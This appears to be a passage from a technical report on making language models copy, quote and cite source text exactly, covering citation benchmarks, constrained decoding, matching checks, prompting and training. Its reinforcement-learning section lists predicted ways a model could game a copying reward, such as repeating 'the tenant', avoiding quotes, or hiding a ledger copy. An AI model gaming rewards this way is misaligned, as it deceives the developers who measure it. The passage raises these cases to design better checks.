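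Choosing evidence for a claim is harder than choosing a field. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) numbered the sentences of long documents and asked models to cite them. GPT-4o scored 65.6 out of 100 for citations that were relevant and supported its statements, and its score for answer quality fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to cite as it wrote. A small model trained on the task scored 72.0 for citations. These models are old, but the difficulty remains because even an exact quotation may not support the whole claim. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) similarly points out that a perfectly copied identifier is still wrong evidence if it belongs to the wrong paragraph.

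Many systems don't cite sources precisely enough for software to insert the exact passage. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Only 12% of the papers had models cite individual sentences, while 43% had them cite whole documents.

### References between tools and agents

Agents can use references to pass values from one tool to another. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a tool call can contain `$1.events[0].id`, which stands for the identifier of the first event that call 1 returned. The model never has to retype the identifier. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), most agent software instead turns everything passed between the model and a tool into text.

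Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, ran agents using GPT-5.4 nano through 1,284 simulated tasks from a student's year. When an agent's context filled up, it handed the remaining work to a new agent. In one version, each agent was told to copy its long instructions verbatim into the handover. After several handovers, two important instructions had disappeared or become badly garbled.

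In the other version, agents passed on their instructions and full history as variables, which are named stored data. They succeeded on 72.5% of the tasks that relied on information from much earlier, compared with 38.5% for the agents that copied. Each run cost $15.60 instead of $13.80. Some of the improvement must come from being able to search the full history, so the difference doesn't measure the harm from miscopied instructions alone.

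### Allowing only words from the source

If the model has to write the passage itself, software can limit its output through source-constrained generation. The software rules out every token that would not continue some passage of the source, then rescales the remaining probabilities, as it does when enforcing a schema.

Suppose the model is quoting from the lease above and has written "The tenant". The next word in the lease is either "may" or "shall", and the model could also end the quotation there.

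| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after the limit |
|---|---|---|
| "must" | 0.60 | 0 |
| "shall" | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| "may" | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| End of quotation | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The model would have written "must", but now it will probably write "shall". It can still make mistakes using only words from the lease. If it chooses "may", it will quote the wrong clause. It can also start or stop in the wrong place. For example, "sublet the flat" is an exact quotation, but it leaves out the "may not" before it.

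DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), a question-answering model that supports its answers with quotations, kept those quotations verbatim by limiting which tokens it could generate. LogitMatch, a recent version of this approach by Semin and colleagues, lets a model begin a quotation with any token from the input. After that, the model can only continue from that point in the input or close the quotation. LogitMatch has to allow for different ways of dividing the text into tokens, because a model may write "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo" even if the input has it as one token.

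In one test, the source had "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. Without LogitMatch, Llama 3.3 70B removed the spaces, so searching the source for its answer found nothing. With LogitMatch, the spaces were kept. LogitMatch generally improved scores on finding grammatical errors, but Llama's score on names fell slightly, from 81.7 to 79.8, so copying the wording exactly evidently doesn't guarantee a better choice of passage. LogitMatch also can't identify which of several identical passages an answer refers to, unless the model adds a number such as "second occurrence".

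A simple limit on what a model can write can even prevent a correct answer. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested one with three small models on their copying benchmark. Exact matches on code rose from 76.9% to 89.4%, but on contracts they fell from 13.7% to zero. The contract task required models to return clauses in JSON, a format that writes line breaks and quotation marks with backslashes. The limit presumably ruled out those backslashes because the contracts didn't contain them.

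CopyGen is a less strict method. It proposes a run of source text and has the model score each token. A small trained component then adjusts the scores, and the software accepts the text up to the first token that fails. This corrected "Ipv" to "IPv" in the random key. Average exact matches rose from 51.9% to 70.3%, and the models wrote about 15 times faster because the software could accept many tokens at once. Adding a fixed bonus to every source token helped very little, since it also makes a model more likely to continue past the end of the passage. CopyGen doesn't guarantee an exact copy, and nearly 30% of outputs were still wrong.

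Both methods need control over token probabilities, which companies often don't offer for the models they host. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) therefore lets the model write freely and then looks for the closest passage in the source.

### Checking the finished copy

The simplest check is to search the source for the model's exact text. A match proves that the words are in the source, but they may still come from the wrong place, so the software should search only the section the model cited.

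If the exact search fails, the software can try a normalised match. Which differences it can safely ignore depends on the text:

| Difference ignored | Where it is usually harmless | A change it could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks and repeated spaces | Ordinary prose | Altered indentation in Python |
| All spaces | Chinese | "now here" for "nowhere" |
| Style of quotation marks | Ordinary prose | A broken string in program code |
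| Letter case | Headings in capitals | "must" for "MUST" |
| Variant forms of characters | Full-width letters in Chinese text | "102" for "10²" |

*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) removes all spaces and converts variant characters with NFKC, a standard method. This is reasonable for Chinese interviews, but NFKC also turns "10²" into "102", which would be dangerous in an engineering document.

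A good way to test a list is to run it on pairs that must not match, such as "may" and "may not", or £1,250 and £9,250. After a match, the software should display the source's characters instead of the model's. The reader then gets an exact quotation even if the model changed an apostrophe.

Accepting the closest passage is riskier. If the real clause is "The tenant may not sublet the flat." and the model writes "The tenant may sublet the flat.", the two differ by four characters out of 35, so a threshold of 85% similarity would accept the misquotation. The software could then display the correct clause next to the model's explanation that subletting is allowed.

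In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used models to extract settings from Chinese test records, and other software used those settings to decide how hard to shake satellite parts. They combined several checks. If a quotation contained an ellipsis, each piece had to appear in the records in the right order, and the extracted value had to agree with those pieces alone. When a quotation failed, the software prompted the model once more with only the relevant part of the records. If a necessary setting still failed the checks, the run stopped.

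Together, the checks stopped all 17 errors in the settings that mattered, including some that the researchers had planted. Without the checks, 16 of those errors would have gone through. Quotation checks alone would not have been enough, because they catch invented content but not omissions. Comparing the answers of two different models helped catch omissions.

A check also has to match each value to its specific place in the source, not just find it somewhere. The same researchers swapped numbers within short summaries of the results, so that each number was real but described the wrong test. Checking whether the numbers appeared in the results table missed the swaps, but checking each number against the cell for its test caught all of them.

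A *checksum* is a short code calculated from a text. With a modern method such as SHA-256, two different texts practically never have the same code, so comparing codes shows whether a file has changed, though not what changed, even if the original is stored elsewhere. Some identifiers, such as payment card numbers, have a simpler check built in. The last digit depends on the others, so changing any single digit makes the number invalid. Software has to do these calculations, since a model could get them wrong too.

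When a user wants only part of a document changed, a marked-up comparison is more useful. If the user asked to change a delivery date, software can reject any difference outside that clause, so a person has to review only one sentence.

Retrying helps when errors vary from run to run. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of being right, at least one of two attempts will be right 99% of the time. But if the model always corrects "reciept" to "receipt", retrying won't help, and the software has to insert the source text itself or return no quotation.

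### Smaller measures

Using short aliases for long identifiers makes miscopying less likely. Software can replace each 32-digit identifier with a label such as `customer3` and restore the original when the model calls a tool. The remaining mistakes can be harder to detect, though, because a wrong label such as `customer4` probably belongs to a real customer. Labels that include part of the customer's name would be harder to confuse.

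Splitting a long copy doesn't by itself make errors rarer, but it makes retries cheaper. If errors are independent and occur once in 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token copy has a 37% chance of being perfect, and allowing one retry raises this to 60%. If software divides the text into ten equal parts, checks each and allows one retry per part, the chance of a perfect copy is

$$\left(1-(1-0.9999^{1000})^2\right)^{10} \approx 91\%$$

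The calculation assumes the software can check each part against the source. Software that has the source could copy the text itself, so splitting is mostly useful when the model has to do more than copy, such as changing certain words.

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to copy exactly. A typical prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) includes the instruction "Never paraphrase, modify, or add to the original text." Such wording probably helps. In the Chinese interviews, where the prompt asked for concerns in the parent's own words but didn't require an exact copy, GPT-5.4 quoted verbatim only 46.9% of the time. In the clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, where the prompt did require an exact copy, the figure was 94.3%. The comparison is rough because the texts, languages and scoring differed.

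The effect of rewording a prompt is hard to predict. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested new wordings of the same request on Qwen3-8B. One lowered the rate of exact matches on scientific articles from 77.2% to 55.9%, while another raised the rate on code from 80.4% to 89.5%. Anyone relying on a prompt should test its exact wording.

Temperature mattered much less. Raising it from 0 to 0.7, while excluding the least likely tokens, changed Qwen3-8B's results on contracts, articles and code by less than 1.5 percentage points. Lowering the temperature is therefore unlikely to fix a model that copies badly, at least on tasks like these.

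### Training models to copy

Further training on examples of exact copying can make models copy much more reliably. In the same benchmark, it raised the three small models' average from 51.9% to 91.3%, and adding CopyGen raised it to 95.2%. The gains were uneven. On random keys, Ministral-8B improved from 42.8% to 98.0%, but Qwen3-4B improved only from 53.6% to 56.0%. In the Chinese interviews, training raised a small model's share of verbatim quotations from 25.0% to 81.0%, though the test used only ten transcripts.

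Models can also learn to copy a whole passage in one step. *Copy that! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans* (2020) trained a model to choose between writing a token and giving a command such as "Copy(1:28)", which is copying by reference inside the model. This ability is hard to add to existing models. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues added a component of this kind to their three models without retraining them, exact matches fell to 32.1%. Changes to the model's design, such as 2D-RoPE, may require training from scratch.

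Another option is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, or reward. Exact copying suits this well because software can calculate the reward by comparing two strings. But the model may find ways to earn the reward without doing what the designers wanted:

- If every verified quotation earns a point, the model can quote "the tenant" over and over. If only failed quotations cost points, it can stop quoting.
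- If the reward is the share of correct characters, writing £9,250 for £1,250 in the payment clause costs only one character in 79.
- If the reward is for a lossless round trip like the one with the ledger, the model can leave the ledger whole or hide a copy of it in one of the files.

These are predictions based on how the rewards work, not observations of what models have done. Zhang, Bai and colleagues guarded against a similar trick by also measuring the length of citations, because a model could otherwise score well by citing the entire document for every statement. A reward for round trips would likewise need a separate check of the intermediate files.

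### Choosing a remedy

Training and instructions reduce errors but don't eliminate them, so they are most useful when no more reliable method is available. When the source exists as text, software rather than the model should copy it wherever possible.

| Task | Best remedy | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting a lease or guideline | Sentence numbers or a citation feature | Whether it is the right passage and includes any exceptions |
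| Quoting when references aren't available | Exact search, one retry, then no quotation | Whether the quotation supports the claim |
| Passing an identifier to a tool | A reference to the earlier result, or an alias | Whether it belongs to the right record |
| Putting an access key in a configuration file | A named variable that software fills in | Whether it is the right key |
| Changing one clause of a contract | The model writes only the new clause | The new clause, and any others that refer to it |
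| Editing code | Search and replace, or line labels as in hashline | Unrequested changes in the new text |
| Handing instructions to another agent | The original text, passed as a variable | Whether the instructions are still current |
| Transcribing a scanned page | Two systems, one without a language model | The page itself, wherever they disagree, plus names and numbers |
| Quoting from memory | Finding the source first | If there is no source, the text should not be in quotation marks |
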